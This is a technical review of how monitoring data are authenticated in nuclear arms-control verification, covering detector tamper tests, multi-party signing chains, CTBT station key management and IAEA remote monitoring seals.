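Norway, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States, the four countries behind the Letterpress exercise, tested some of these ideas in June 2022 as the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership. They worked at the Y-12 National Security Complex, an American nuclear weapons plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. *2022 Data Authentication Demonstration* (Brotz, Connolly and colleagues, 2023) describes the test, which was set under a hypothetical disarmament agreement. The partners wanted to learn how the host's certification procedures affect the inspector's confidence in the data produced afterwards.

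The test device was Sandia's wired Chain of Custody Item Monitor, an electronic seal that uses optical fiber. A partner country other than the United States supplied it to Y-12, so it was treated as the inspector's equipment, and the plant had to confirm for itself that it was safe.

The monitor's tamper protection makes the device hard for the host to inspect. If the host opens the case to look for a transmitter, it may erase the key and leave the inspector with a monitor that no longer works. The host could examine the device before it has a key, or dismantle a duplicate, but then it has to know that nobody has changed the device since. Sandia preferred the elliptic-curve version of the DSA because it needs less computing, but its signatures can also carry hidden messages.

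Y-12 had an advantage as a host because an American laboratory had designed the monitor, so the plant could ask colleagues how it worked. A Russian plant would have had to rely on documents from the American side. The four countries are also friendly with one another, so the exercise is better evidence about procedures than about determined cheating.

### Repeating the same random settings

Dismantling a copy says nothing about changes made to the device in use after the selection. Vavrek and colleagues proposed a way to test that device itself. Their method comes from fuzz testing, in which programmers feed random inputs to software to see whether it crashes. Here the inspector looks for a change in behavior instead:

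1. Before shipping the detector, the inspector runs it through a secret list of random settings and keeps the results.
2. The host receives the detector for certification and may tamper with it.
3. Both sides make the treaty measurement.
4. The host returns the detector at once, so that it has no chance to undo any tampering.
5. The inspector runs the same list of settings again and compares the results.

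A radioactive source never gives exactly the same counts twice, so the comparison has to allow for chance. The team's detector sorted gamma rays by energy into 1,024 channels. For each channel, they squared the difference between the old and new counts, divided by the sum of the two counts, and then averaged over all the channels:

χ²/ν = (1/1024) Σ (p − p′)² / (p + p′)

Here p and p′ are the counts in the same channel in the first and second runs. Two untampered runs give a value of about 1. For example, two counts of around 400 typically differ by about 28, and 28² divided by 800 is 0.98. Tampering that adds 10 percent would turn a count of 400 into 440, and that difference alone contributes 40² divided by 840, or 1.9.

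The team made 100 runs of 30 seconds each with a four-inch cube of sodium iodide and a weak cesium-137 source. They randomly varied the detector's gain and the width of its electronic pulses.

In the first attack, the host has removed 10 percent of a warhead's nuclear material and wants to hide the loss. The malicious code duplicates 10 percent of the detected gamma rays, but only between 2 and 3 pm, during the inspection. It replaces functions in a standard software library and leaves the analysis program unchanged, so a hash of the program would still match. The test used random settings, including a system clock time between 1 and 4 pm. Every comparison stayed below the alarm level of 2 with the untouched detector, but 38 of the 100 crossed it with the tampered one. About a third would be expected to, because the malicious code was active for one of the three hours.

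In the second attack, the code checks the total count and drops or duplicates gamma rays to bring it close to the expected figure. Unusual gain and pulse settings produced unusual totals, which triggered the code, and 70 of the 100 comparisons crossed the alarm level. The team had raised that level to 4 this time, probably because the detector's response had drifted between sessions. But the first comparison on the untouched detector also exceeded it, perhaps because the equipment was still starting up. Under the team's rule that a single crossing raises the alarm, the inspector would have accused an innocent host.

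This is a serious problem because the team ran both sequences in the same place within a few hours, whereas under a treaty the second would follow weeks later, possibly in another country and at another temperature. A higher alarm level would reduce the false alarms but let small alterations through. Vavrek and colleagues suggest detector materials that are less sensitive to temperature.

The method also finds only those switches that the random settings trigger. Had the first attack been active for one minute instead of an hour, each random clock setting would have had a 1 in 180 chance of hitting it, and 100 runs would have missed it more than half the time. Code that activates only when it detects plutonium would not react to cesium, so the inspector might need plutonium or uranium test sources. Designers of warhead detectors also deliberately give users few settings to change, so there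 is little to randomize. The paper presents the test as one of several tools for making cheating difficult and expensive, and the results support that limited claim.

### When the inspector has to convince someone else

Even a sound device with a secret key may leave the inspector unable to prove anything to others. Simmons notes that this does not always matter. A government needs only to convince itself if it plans to respond alone, as the United States did when it resumed atmospheric nuclear testing in 1962, after the Soviet Union broke a joint test moratorium in 1961. But if it wants the United Nations or its allies to act, it has to show them evidence that it could not have made up.

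Neither a shared key nor the basic two-key borehole design provides such evidence, because the United States could have made the record itself under either one.

A host that had the key could forge records. It could also discredit a damaging but genuine record by publishing the key and arguing that anyone could have made the record. Sending a hash of each day's records to several other governments would make this harder, because any record covered by a hash they received before the key was published could not have been forged afterward.

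Simmons adds an arbiter to the usual pair of sender and receiver. When a message is disputed, the arbiter certifies whether the sender could have produced it under the agreed rules. This cannot prove that the sender did, but the rules can make any other origin extremely unlikely.

### One signing box from each party

Sandia first considered a single key to which the host, the inspector and the arbiter would each contribute. One version combined three random strings of bits so that each bit of the key was 1 if an odd number of the parties had a 1 in that position. Someone who knows only one or two of the strings learns nothing about the key. The logic was sound, but Simmons reports that the obstacle was the parties' trust in the equipment, presumably because somebody would have had to build the box that combined the strings.

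The solution was to give each party its own box. With three parties, it could work like this:

1. The American box transforms the seismic data with a writing key that only the United States knows.
2. The Soviet box transforms the result with a key that only the Soviet Union knows.
3. The arbiter's box transforms that result with a third key, and the station transmits it.
4. All parties have all three reading keys. Each undoes the three transformations in reverse order and checks the data, station number, date and message number.

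The boxes can use different algorithms and key lengths. To forge a record, the United States or the Soviet Union would need the other's key and the arbiter's. If Moscow published its key to discredit a record, the Americans could imitate two of the boxes but would still lack the arbiter's key.

*How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, the 1988 paper, claims four properties for such a chain:

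- No participant has to keep any of the data secret from another at any time.
- No party, and no group smaller than all the parties together, can produce a forgery that the others cannot detect.
- Nothing that one party does alone can reduce the others' confidence in the data.
- The inspector can persuade third parties by logic that the data are authentic.

The paper allows for "two or more" channels, but if the audience includes outsiders, the last two claims require a third channel, whose box comes from a party that neither side controls. Suppose only the United States and the Soviet Union had boxes, and Moscow published its key. The Americans would then have both keys. They would still know that the record was genuine, because Moscow never had the American key, but a neutral government could no longer rule out an American forgery.

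If the host and the arbiter both gave away their keys, the inspector in the three-box design would be sure of the record but unable to prove it to others, as in the basic design. Simmons thought this improbable. Using three boxes in series also increases data loss. If each box is out of service 1 percent of the time, and they fail at different times, the station loses about 3 percent of its data, or eleven days' worth a year.

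The chain is hard to reconcile with the Los Alamos rules on equipment. The slides by MacArthur and colleagues list "No secret keys" as a design principle for both sides, since neither will accept a part that it cannot examine. Simmons's boxes have to contain secret keys, and each is deliberately closed to the other parties. Random selection could partly reconcile the two approaches. Each party would supply several boxes without keys, the others would dismantle some of them, and a box chosen for use would create its key only after being selected. The others would still have to trust that nobody altered the box between its selection and the creation of its key.

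### Three signatures on a wrong reading

The 1988 paper concludes that, after nearly two decades of work, "a complete technical solution is in hand" for trustworthy verification of treaty compliance. But it assumes that the measuring system is sound, so that the parties can cheat only by manipulating the data. Under that assumption, and given a third box and ciphers that hold, the claim is close to true, but it goes too far as a claim about verifying a treaty.

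All the boxes work on the same measurement, so if someone has turned down the seismometer's gain, the American, Soviet and neutral boxes will each authenticate a false reading. The chain could even do harm, because a government unfamiliar with the details may mistake three independent authentications for three independent observations. The paper says each participant "need only trust the part of the whole which he contributed", but they all depend on a single sensor, which at most one of them contributed.

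The parties could extend the chain to the sensor if each installed its own seismometer and connected it to its own box. The readings would differ slightly, so each box would have to authenticate its own, and comparing the three would reveal if one seismometer had its gain turned down. This requires three instruments instead of one, and it would not stop a host from muffling the explosion, since all three would then correctly record a weaker signal.

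## The test-ban treaty's monitoring network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) opened for signature in 1996 and bans all nuclear test explosions. Sandia designed its borehole station for two rivals, but the CTBT's stations serve every member. A state that hosts a station is also an inspector, because it can obtain the data from all the other stations. The treaty takes effect only after 44 named states have ratified it, which has not happened. Meanwhile, a preparatory commission in Vienna, known as CTBTO, runs the monitoring network provisionally.

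### Rules on signing and sharing

The treaty lists 321 stations. Of these, 170 record ground motion, 11 record sound in the oceans, 60 record very low-pitched sound in the air, and 80 sample the air for radioactive material. About 254 of them, or four in five, were in place in April 2011, according to *CTBTO* (Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues, 2012), a handbook chapter written mainly by the treaty organization's own staff. The network has grown since.

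The treaty (CTBTO 2023) does not prescribe particular cryptography. Its Protocol requires each host to cooperate with the organization's Technical Secretariat "in accordance with the security and authentication requirements" in a set of operational manuals. The host must also let the Secretariat check the equipment and communication links, and make any changes needed to meet agreed requirements. The manuals are not part of the treaty, so the Secretariat can revise them with the approval of the Executive Council, a body of 51 member states. Leaving these requirements to the manuals was sensible, because the network's original signature method did not last 20 years and amending a treaty is slow.

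The Protocol also gives every member "open, equal, timely and convenient access" to all the network's data, raw or processed, so there is no reason to encrypt the records to hide them from the host. The 50 primary seismic stations, which report continuously, can send their data to Vienna directly or through the host's national data center.

The CTBTO's International Data Centre in Vienna analyzes the records and publishes lists of events, but the treaty leaves the final judgment about what each event was to member states. *Putting the CTBT into practice* (Coxhead and Jepsen, 2009) contrasts this with nuclear safeguards and the Chemical Weapons Convention, where an international agency assesses the evidence and reports on compliance. Because each government under the CTBT must reach its own judgment, each needs its own way to check that a record is genuine.

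### Why shared keys do not suit 182 signatories

The CTBT had 182 signatories in 2011. If they had all shared a station's MAC key, any of them could have forged its data, which is why Draelos recommended public keys. A separate secret key for each state would prevent such forgery, but the station would have to attach 182 tags to every record. Even with 4-byte tags, that adds 728 bytes to a ten-second seismic record of about 1,200 bytes. The network would also need more than 58,000 secret keys. With digital signatures, a station needs one private key and adds one signature to each record.

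Draelos also considered whether and where in the network to authenticate data, and recommended doing so at all critical stations. If the data center in Vienna were the first to sign the data, members would have to trust that nobody had altered it on the way there.

To use public keys, every member has to know which key belongs to which station. In *A key management concept for the CTBT International Monitoring System*, Craft proposed solving this with certificates, much as industry did. A certificate is a statement, signed by a certificate authority, that a particular public key belongs to a particular station. CTBTO runs the certificate authority for this network.

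### Distributing trust in the certificates

A certificate authority that issued a certificate for a false key could make forged data pass as genuine. Crawford and Chadwick, in *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system*, describe how one international organization dealt with this risk. They do not name the organization, but its project is almost certainly the test-ban network, because it began in early 1999, monitored the air, the oceans and the earth, and put a 40-byte signature in each frame of data.

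The designers wanted no single person to control any part of the system that others had to trust. They considered threshold cryptography, which splits a private key among several parties so that a minimum number of them must act together to sign. But several governments insisted on the Digital Signature Standard, which had no practical threshold version. These governments objected to RSA because its keys can encrypt as well as sign, and they did not want an organization acting in their name to spread encryption technology around the world.

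The designers therefore enforced the minimum number by procedure:

1. A team at the station generates the key pair while observers watch.
2. The observers send the public key to the key management center in messages that they sign themselves.
3. A group of officials checks those signatures and confirms that the observers were at the station.
4. If enough of the officials agree, the certificate authority issues the certificate.

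Some instruments deep underground could not produce a standard certificate request, which normally includes a signature to show that the applicant holds the private key. The observers instead read the public key from each of these devices and vouched for it.

The preference for a signing-only standard had a drawback that Crawford and Chadwick do not discuss. DSA signatures, including the elliptic-curve version adopted since, can carry Simmons's hidden messages. A station that makes four signatures every ten seconds with 256-bit keys could leak about 1.1 megabytes a day, and the recipient could collect the message from the network's open archive without drawing attention. The danger is probably modest at a remote seismic vault, where a signing device could gather little useful information, but a host with a station near a military site would have reason to worry.

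### One data frame on its way to Vienna

Consider a primary station with a single seismometer that records ground motion in three directions: vertical, north-south and east-west. Coyne and colleagues describe the format it uses, called CD-1.1:

1. The digitizer, which turns the seismometer's electrical signal into numbers, takes at least 40 samples a second in each direction. The station groups them into frames of up to ten seconds.
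2. The samples from each direction go into a channel subframe of their own, and the station signs each subframe.
3. The station adds a sequence number, signs the whole frame and puts this signature at the end.
4. The frame travels over CTBTO's communications network to the International Data Centre, which returns messages that show which sequence numbers have arrived.
5. The data center checks the signatures with the public key in the station's certificate. National data centers can check the same signatures for themselves.

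Signing each channel separately lets a state forward the vertical channel alone with its signature intact. This can help the 120 auxiliary seismic stations, which send data by e-mail and only when the data center requests them, usually after the primary stations have detected something within 30 degrees of them. One of the permitted e-mail formats carries the original subframe together with its signature. If a station signs only the e-mail, the signature shows only that the data have not changed since the e-mail was signed, and by then the record may have been in the host's building for hours.

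If each sample takes 3 bytes, ten seconds of one channel takes 1,200 bytes. The original 40-byte signature adds 3.3 percent, and a 64-byte signature from an elliptic-curve scheme with 256-bit keys adds 5.3 percent. This station's frame has three channels and four signatures, so the signatures actually add 4.4 or 7.1 percent, before counting headers. Compressing the samples would raise these percentages.

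Bandwidth is therefore a minor expense, but checking the signatures takes more planning. Many primary stations are arrays, groups of seismometers spread over several kilometers, and a new array needs at least 12 channels. If 12 channels share a frame, the station sends 13 signatures every ten seconds, or about 112,000 a day. Crawford and Chadwick reported that the computing load at the data centers was not trivial in the early years.

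Stations that report continuously must deliver at least 98 percent of their data, and 97 percent must reach Vienna within five minutes of recording. A host that routes the frames through its own data center can read them first, but has little time to do so. The 98 percent rule still lets a station send nothing for about a week every year. Stations that test for radioactive particles may be down for up to 15 days a year, up to seven of them in a row.

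### Aging algorithms and failed signatures

CTBTO adopted the Digital Signature Standard in 1999, with keys of up to 1,024 bits and the SHA-1 hash function. Researchers later found weaknesses in SHA-1, and 1,024-bit keys no longer gave an adequate safety margin. Miljanovic, Marty and colleagues describe the move to the elliptic-curve version of the Digital Signature Algorithm in *Improvements to the Standard Station Interface (SSI) software*. Sandia's slides listed the new algorithm in 2014, but CTBTO's own station software gained it only around 2018, when stations in Brazil, Paraguay and Ukraine tried it.

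The same update added support for a new signing token, the small hardware device that holds the private key. The older token cost more than 1,000 euros and its maker was ending production, while the new one costs 56 euros. CTBTO first tried the new token at Freyung in Germany.

An old algorithm also weakens old evidence, because anyone who one day computed a station's 1,024-bit private key could forge a record dated 2005. Open sharing gives some protection, because many governments hold copies they received at the time, and a forged record would not match them.

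According to Sandia's slides, when a signature fails, the data center does not use the data to detect events. Crawford and Chadwick write that operators receive an alert, and that national data centers may keep their own tally of failures, which makes it harder to hide one. If a station signs with a key that has no certificate, its data remain suspended until someone visits the site and restores it. CTBTO also publishes revocation lists, which show when a certificate stopped being valid.

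Excluding unverified data is reasonable, but it lets a host block its own station's data by damaging the signatures. This has the same effect on event detection as cutting the line, and it looks more like an accident. Accidental failures do occur, and Miljanovic and colleagues call the network's handling of keys and certificates "a frequent source of deployment problems". If stations often fail the check by accident, a failure at a suspicious moment is weak evidence of tampering. More reliable certificate software would therefore help the inspectors as well as the technicians. Analysts should also keep data that fail the check and examine them by hand, because a record with a bad signature may still show an explosion.

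### Station operators who make their own keys

The system's weakest point is the host's control of the signing equipment. CTBTO's *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations* announces an April 2026 course in Austria on public key infrastructure (PKI), the system of keys and certificates. Signatory states nominate the participants, who learn to generate key pairs, request certificates and install them at the stations. The person who creates a station's private key may therefore work for the state that the station monitors.

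The operator should never see the private key. According to Sandia's slides, the security token generates the key pair internally, and the operator uploads only the public key. Güralp, which makes seismic digitizers, states in its *CD1.1 User Manual* (2010) that the private key stays in the hardware and nobody can retrieve it. Coyne and colleagues add that the device resists tampering and that the system reports any attempt to obtain the key.

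But a certificate request proves that the applicant can use the private key, not where the key is kept. An operator working alone could generate a pair in ordinary software, save a copy and request a certificate for it. In the early design, observers at the station were meant to prevent this. The 2026 course outline lists the operator's steps without mentioning observers, although CTBTO may still require them. A token could also help by using a key installed at the factory to sign a statement that it had generated the new pair itself.

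The CTBTO could instead generate the keys in Vienna and ship the tokens with the keys already loaded. This would prevent the host from keeping a copy, but it would let the host argue that someone in Vienna had kept one and forged an incriminating record. It is better to generate each key inside its token, at the station, with both sides present.

The token can sign false data even if its key is perfectly guarded, because it signs whatever the station's equipment passes to it. CTBTO's station software, which more than 100 sites use, collects the data from the digitizer, has them signed and sends them on. It runs on a computer in the host's territory, and Miljanovic and colleagues list a ready-made virtual machine among the ways to install it. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs inside a real one, and whoever controls the real computer controls the data that reach the simulated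 one. An operator with that access could alter the samples before the token signs them.

So a determined host could sign false data at such a station without learning the key. The attack is harder where the digitizer signs the data itself, as Güralp's can, because the host would have to alter the digitizer or feed it a false electrical signal. It is harder still if the digitizer sits at the bottom of the borehole with the seismometer. Crawford and Chadwick report that the designers wanted signing as close to the sensor as possible but found it impractical at some sites. CTBTO should insist on signing that close to the sensor at any station whose host might have something to hide.

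### Alarms and inspections of the station

The main physical safeguard is a switch that reports when someone opens the vault. It is useful against an intruder but much weaker against the host, which has legitimate reasons to enter. Crawford and Chadwick note that scheduled maintenance sets off the same alarms, and that staff dismiss them after checking the published maintenance plan. A host could make changes during a planned visit. If it controls the computer that assembles the frames, it could also report an open vault as closed.

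Before a station joins the network, CTBTO examines and certifies it. Certification here means the inspector's approval of the station, not the host's approval of a device. *Certification of U. S. International Monitoring System Stations*, by Herrington, Rembold and colleagues, describes the preparations for an American array at Mina, Nevada. Sandia tested the signing equipment in a simulated station, reviewed its software and physical security, and tried changing its keys remotely. The CTBTO team's tests could include cutting the power, removing the satellite clock signal and sending commands to check that the station authenticated them.

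These checks show that a station works when its host is honest. They were worth doing, since Herrington and colleagues reported that authentication had been hard to implement correctly, partly because operators and manufacturers lacked detailed specifications. The checks are much weaker evidence about a host that changes the equipment after the team leaves. The Secretariat's right to return and check the equipment helps, especially if its staff compare the software with a reference copy. The staff could also run a portable seismometer beside the station's own for a few days. A host could stop cheating during the visit, but comparing the station's noise before and after it stopped could expose the change.

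Air-sampling stations have a weakness that seismic stations do not. At manual stations, an operator changes the filter every day and places it in front of a radiation detector. The signature covers the measured spectrum but not the filter, so an operator who put in a clean filter would produce a genuine measurement of the wrong object. CTBTO can send filters to one of 16 laboratories for a second analysis, but this would not reveal a swap made before the first measurement.

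### Comparison with other countries' stations

According to Sandia's slides, the network combines data security with geophysical analysis, in which analysts watch each station for sudden changes in background noise and compare its signals with those of other stations. Coxhead and Jepsen make the same argument. Stations in several countries usually detect an event of interest, so one host cannot erase the evidence. The network detected North Korea's nuclear tests in 2006 and 2009, both small by the standards of early tests elsewhere.

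A host could replace ten minutes of its record with an old recording of quiet ground. Analysts in Vienna report around 100 events a day. If the station would normally detect a third of them, the chance that at least one reaches it in any ten-minute period is about 20 percent. In that case, the false record would lack a signal that neighboring stations show, and analysts could notice. A smarter host would remove only its own explosion from the live record. It could prepare because it would know the time of the explosion in advance, but it would have only a few minutes to make the change before the delivery deadline. An array makes this harder, because the same wave must cross all the seismometers with the right delays.

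Comparing data across stations works very well against a host that invents an event to incriminate a neighbor, because a real explosion large enough to matter would also show up at other stations. It also works well against a host that tries to hide a large explosion, since foreign stations would record it.

Checking the host's data against foreign records works badly in the case that matters most, a small or muffled explosion that only the host's own station can record. If the host removes the signal from its data, foreign records cannot reveal the change, because the signal never reached the foreign stations. The host therefore gains nothing by falsifying data on a large test, which those stations would also record, and is least likely to be caught when the test is small.

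The air samplers partly fill this gap, because radioactive gas that leaks from a test can drift to a station abroad that the host does not control. The CTBTO designed the network to have at least a 90 percent chance of detecting, within about two weeks, a one-kiloton explosion that occurs in the atmosphere or vents into it. A small test that stayed sealed underground might leave no trace in the air. States can also use satellites and the many seismometers outside the treaty's network, some of which may be closer to the test.

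The host controls the signing equipment, so signed data from its own station is stronger evidence against the host than in its favor. If the station at Mina recorded an explosion in Nevada, the United States could hardly claim that a foreigner had forged the record, because Americans had held the key throughout. If the station recorded no explosion, a skeptical government would want to know who had access to the vault. The reverse was true in Simmons's basic borehole design, because the inspector held the writing key.

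### Readings taken during an on-site inspection

If the network detects something suspicious, a member state can ask for an inspection on the ground. At least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members must approve the request. Up to 40 inspectors may then search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometers for as long as 130 days. Inspections cannot take place until the treaty is in force, so there is still time to decide how to protect the inspectors' readings.

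In *Methodology For Monitoring the Correctness Of the Transmission Of Data*, a poster from a Moscow nuclear university for a CTBTO conference, Mukhortova and Afonin compare two ways to authenticate inspection data. Inspectors would enter readings on tablets and send them to a server at the inspection base, and each reading would carry either a message authentication code (MAC) or an elliptic-curve signature. The MAC was faster in their tests. They recommend it for large volumes of routine data, with frequent key changes, and recommend signatures for critical evidence.

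Speed is a weak reason to choose the MAC here. The tests used a desktop computer, so the results do not show how a tablet would perform, but the workload is small either way. If all 40 inspectors sent one reading every second, the server would have to check 40 signatures a second, which an ordinary computer can do easily. The inspected state could also dismiss any reading protected only by a MAC as fabricated, and it is hard to know when taking a routine reading whether it will become critical evidence a month later.

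Mukhortova and Afonin also suggest signatures that only chosen parties can check, including a variant that would let only the CTBTO's servers and the inspected state verify a reading. They see this as protection for inspectors, since a blackmailer gains little from a signed record that outsiders cannot verify. It would also serve the inspected state better than a MAC, because the state could confirm that the attached bits were a proper signature.

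The drawback is that the member states have to judge the results, but such a signature usually convinces only the chosen verifier, because that verifier could have produced it itself. A council member shown the reading would have to take the CTBTO's word for it. Another variant on the poster allows someone to convert the restricted signature into an ordinary one later, which would suit an inspection better if the rules specify in advance who may convert it and when. A simpler method would be for an inspector and the host's escort both to sign a hash of each day's readings, much as inspectors and escorts signed measurements under the INF Treaty. Neither side could then change the day's record without the other, and every member state could check it.

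## IAEA remote monitoring

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from power plants and other civilian uses to weapons. States accept these checks in safeguards agreements, and 191 states had one in force in June 2025. Many of the IAEA's instruments stay in the plants between inspections. The IAEA usually encrypts the data they send, so the plant's operator carries the data across its own network without being able to read them. The test-ban network, by contrast, lets every member read its signed records.

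### From the plant to Vienna

Cameras photograph places that nuclear material has to pass through, such as the pool where a reactor's spent fuel cools, and radiation detectors register when material moves. An electronic seal on a closed container sends pulses of light around a loop of optical fiber that runs through the lid, and a break in the light means that someone has opened the container.

Inspectors used to collect all these records in person. With remote transmission, computers at the IAEA's headquarters or a regional office fetch them over a network. *Standardization and Integration of Unattended and Remote Monitoring Systems*, the summary of a 2002 workshop at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, describes the IAEA's draft guidelines at the time. Equipment had to authenticate data before they left a sealed enclosure that would show tampering. Certified encrypted connections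 could protect data traveling between the IAEA's own computers. The guidelines also called for 100 days of storage on site, so that a broken connection would delay the records without losing them.

The IAEA began sending data this way in 1998, and by 2022 it was receiving more than 1,790 data streams from 32 states. It estimated that the practice saved about 277 person-days of inspection in 2010. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that the agency approved routine remote transmission at reactors in the United Arab Emirates the previous year. The agency also relies on remote transmission at Ukraine's central spent fuel store at Chornobyl, and will do so at a large fuel plant under construction in Japan. Remote data have mattered most where inspectors could not easily go, particularly in wartime Ukraine.

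The same report puts the availability of cameras, seals and other unattended systems above 99.9 percent. The IAEA calculates this as one minus the ratio of failures to the number of times it used a system. Failures are therefore rare, but the figure doesn't measure how long they last, and a host that wants to hide something needs only one gap that is long enough.

The IAEA has nearly finished replacing its older cameras. It is also introducing a new electronic seal, the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal, which was in use at eight facilities in four states by mid-2025. The seal it replaces used a shared-key authenticator, according to the 2002 workshop summary. The word "Asymmetric" in the new seal's name suggests that it uses digital signatures.

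### Four generations of keys

A large store may hold hundreds of sealed containers, each with its own keys. In a 2014 Sandia paper, *Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption*, Coram, Hymel and colleagues describe how the laboratory simplified key management over four generations of a battery-powered seal called an item monitor. They treat the operator as an adversary and assume that the operator does not receive the monitoring data.

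The first generation used only shared keys. Each monitor had one key for encryption and another for authentication. Staff loaded both into the monitor by hand, then loaded copies into the inspector's computer. Coram and colleagues call the authenticators digital signatures, but they are MACs, so a thief with both keys could forge a monitor's messages. But shared-key cryptography used little battery power and ran on simple electronics that an inspector could take apart and understand.

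In all four generations, if someone tries to get inside the monitor, it destroys its keys and switches to a default key, which the inspector recognizes as a warning.

In the second generation, the monitor generates its own signing keys and never releases the private one. It sends the public key to the inspector when it first connects. But that message crosses the operator's network, which allows the following attack:

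1. The monitor sends its public key.
2. The operator intercepts it and sends the inspector a public key of its own instead.
3. Someone opens the container, and the monitor signs a message reporting this.
4. The operator intercepts the message, changes "open" to "closed" and signs the result with its own private key.
5. The inspector checks the signature with the key received in step 2 and finds it valid.

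The operator has not broken any cryptography or touched the monitor. But it must intercept every later message, because a single genuine one would fail the inspector's check. It also needs the encryption key, since the monitor encrypts its messages. Coram and colleagues consider this a serious but insufficient obstacle, because staff loaded the key from outside, where someone could have stolen it.

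The inspector could prevent the attack by copying each public key directly from the monitor, but would then have to keep a trusted list of all the keys. The third generation avoids this with a signing authority, a device that the inspector controls. Before a monitor goes to the plant, it sends its public key to the signing authority over a secure channel, for example at the inspector's headquarters. The authority signs the key and returns the signature, which the monitor stores. When the monitor connects from the plant, it sends its public key and the authority's signature.

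The inspector's computer already holds the authority's public key and uses it to check the authority's signature on the key sent in the connection message. The operator can intercept the message and insert its own key, but it cannot forge the authority's signature, so the inspector's computer rejects the substitute. The operator can only pass on the genuine key or block it.

The monitor also stores the authority's public key at the start, so it can check that commands come from the inspector's computer.

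The system's security now depends on the authority's private key. Someone who stole it could endorse any number of false monitors, a danger that led the test-ban network's designers to require several officials to agree on each certificate. Sandia also left out the expiry dates that ordinary certificates carry, judging them unnecessary, so the inspector has to keep a separate list of monitors it no longer trusts. The signed statement should also include the monitor's serial number. Otherwise, an operator might be able to present the genuine key of a monitor on an empty container as that of a monitor on a full one.

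In the fourth generation, staff no longer load encryption keys by hand, which were the last keys loaded that way. The monitor creates a temporary key pair, signs the temporary public key with its permanent private key and sends the public key and signature to the inspector's computer. The computer checks the signature, generates half of a new encryption key and encrypts that half so that only the monitor's temporary private key can decrypt it. The monitor and the computer then swap roles to exchange the second half.

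Both sides discard the temporary keys afterwards, so an operator who recorded all the traffic and extracted the monitor's permanent key years later still could not decrypt the recordings. The two sides can also repeat the exchange whenever they like, so no encryption key needs to last as long as the device.

| Generation | Secret keys loaded by hand for 1,000 monitors | Why the inspector trusts a monitor's signing key |
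|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | Staff loaded the shared key themselves |
| 2 | 1,000 | It arrived over the operator's network, protected only by encryption |
| 3 | 1,000 | The signing authority endorsed it |
| 4 | None | The signing authority endorsed it |

Sandia aimed to upgrade its cameras, motion detectors and door switches to the fourth generation by the end of 2016. The plan solved the inspector's key-management problem but did not help an operator find out what the monitor was sending.

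### What the state and the operator may see

The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement entitles a state to the results of inspections and the conclusions the IAEA draws from them. The Model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it, lets the IAEA transmit data from unattended instruments and requires it to take account of the state's commercial and design secrets. Neither document gives the state a general right to read the raw data. The IAEA instead settles practical arrangements with each state in advance.

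The main exception in practice is joint use, in which the IAEA and a national or regional nuclear authority rely on the same instrument. Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, is the best-known regional authority. According to the IAEA, such authorities have supplied surveillance cameras for joint use and written software for reviewing the data. Euratom also inspects the operator, so giving Euratom a copy of the data is not the same as giving the operator one.

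Shared equipment brings back the problem of authenticating equipment, because a camera that a state supplied may contain a hidden switch. Haddal, DeLand and colleagues explain in *Cybersecurity for Safeguards* that the IAEA has an independent party look for weaknesses in new equipment before authorizing it. The reviewers come from a different member state's support program than the developers. This precaution is sensible, but it covers only the version the reviewers saw, and Haddal and colleagues recommend a new review after every modification. The 2002 workshop had already noted that seals and cameras could wait in a member state for months before coming under the IAEA's control.

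Sharing data safely requires separate keys for signing and encryption. A camera can sign each picture with its private key and then encrypt the picture and signature together. If the IAEA gives a national authority the decryption key and the camera's public key, the authority can read every picture and check that it is genuine, but cannot forge one. With the first-generation item monitor, the IAEA could safely share the decryption key but not the authentication key, so the authority could read the messages but not verify them.

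Coram and colleagues describe a way to share monitoring data with the operator after a delay. The inspector first confirms the operator's declarations about its nuclear material. The monitor and the inspector then agree on a new encryption key, and the inspector gives the operator the encrypted data and the old key. The operator can decrypt the earlier data but not data encrypted with the new key.

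This resembles Simmons's delayed keys for seismic stations, but here the inspector withholds the key so that the operator cannot adjust its declarations to match what the instruments recorded. If an operator knew that a camera had missed the removal of a fuel assembly, it could leave the removal out of its report. The inspector may therefore need to withhold the key for weeks or months, far longer than Simmons's scheme required.

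As in the earlier delayed-key designs, the operator should decrypt its own recording of the traffic rather than a copy from the inspector, and should receive a hash of each key before the monitor uses it.

### Who benefits from encryption

At the 2002 workshop, Tony Capel's analysis of the IAEA's requirements found that demands for authentication came mainly from the IAEA and demands for confidentiality came mainly from member states. States do not want outsiders to see pictures of their plants or to learn when plutonium moves. Encrypting the international link meets that concern and does not require hiding anything from the state itself.

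Hiding data from the operator is a separate choice from authenticating it. It has some value for cameras, because an operator that sees the pictures learns where the blind spots are and whether dust has covered the lens. Workshop participants also discussed ways to keep anyone from knowing whether a device was working, and worried that messages sent when something triggered a sensor would stand out. One suggestion was to transmit data at random times. Sending messages of equal length on a fixed schedule would conceal the triggers just as well and would also keep information from leaking through message timing.

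Encrypting a seal's messages hides much less from the operator, who already knows when it has opened a container. The encryption mainly hides the battery level and other signs that the seal may soon fail. The IAEA could probably let operators read most seal messages immediately with little harm to monitoring.

The host worries most about cameras, which send far more data. A camera that takes a 500-kilobyte picture every ten minutes sends 72 megabytes a day, about four times as much as the borehole's seismic channel. If the pictures are encrypted, the host cannot check them for hidden data.

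Many states accept encrypted monitoring because they helped to develop the equipment, trust the IAEA or regard the plant as commercially rather than militarily sensitive. The IAEA's practice is therefore good evidence that encrypted monitoring works with a cooperative host, but weaker evidence of how a suspicious host would respond to an instrument in a military facility.

### Signing a copy of the operator's own data

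Plants already have many instruments, such as scales and barcode readers. If inspectors could use a trustworthy copy of the data from these instruments, they would need less foreign equipment. The Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS) takes this approach. Sandia developed it with the European Commission, whose nuclear inspectors are the intended users.

In *Prototype Hardware and Software for the Secure Branching of Facility Instrumentation*, Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues describe a plastic box of about 10 by 6 by 4 centimeters that sits in the cable between the operator's sensor and the operator's computer. The operator's signal passes through the box on a continuous wire. The box copies the signal, groups the data into packets, and time-stamps, signs and encrypts each packet before sending it to the inspector's computer. It also sends regular heartbeat messages.

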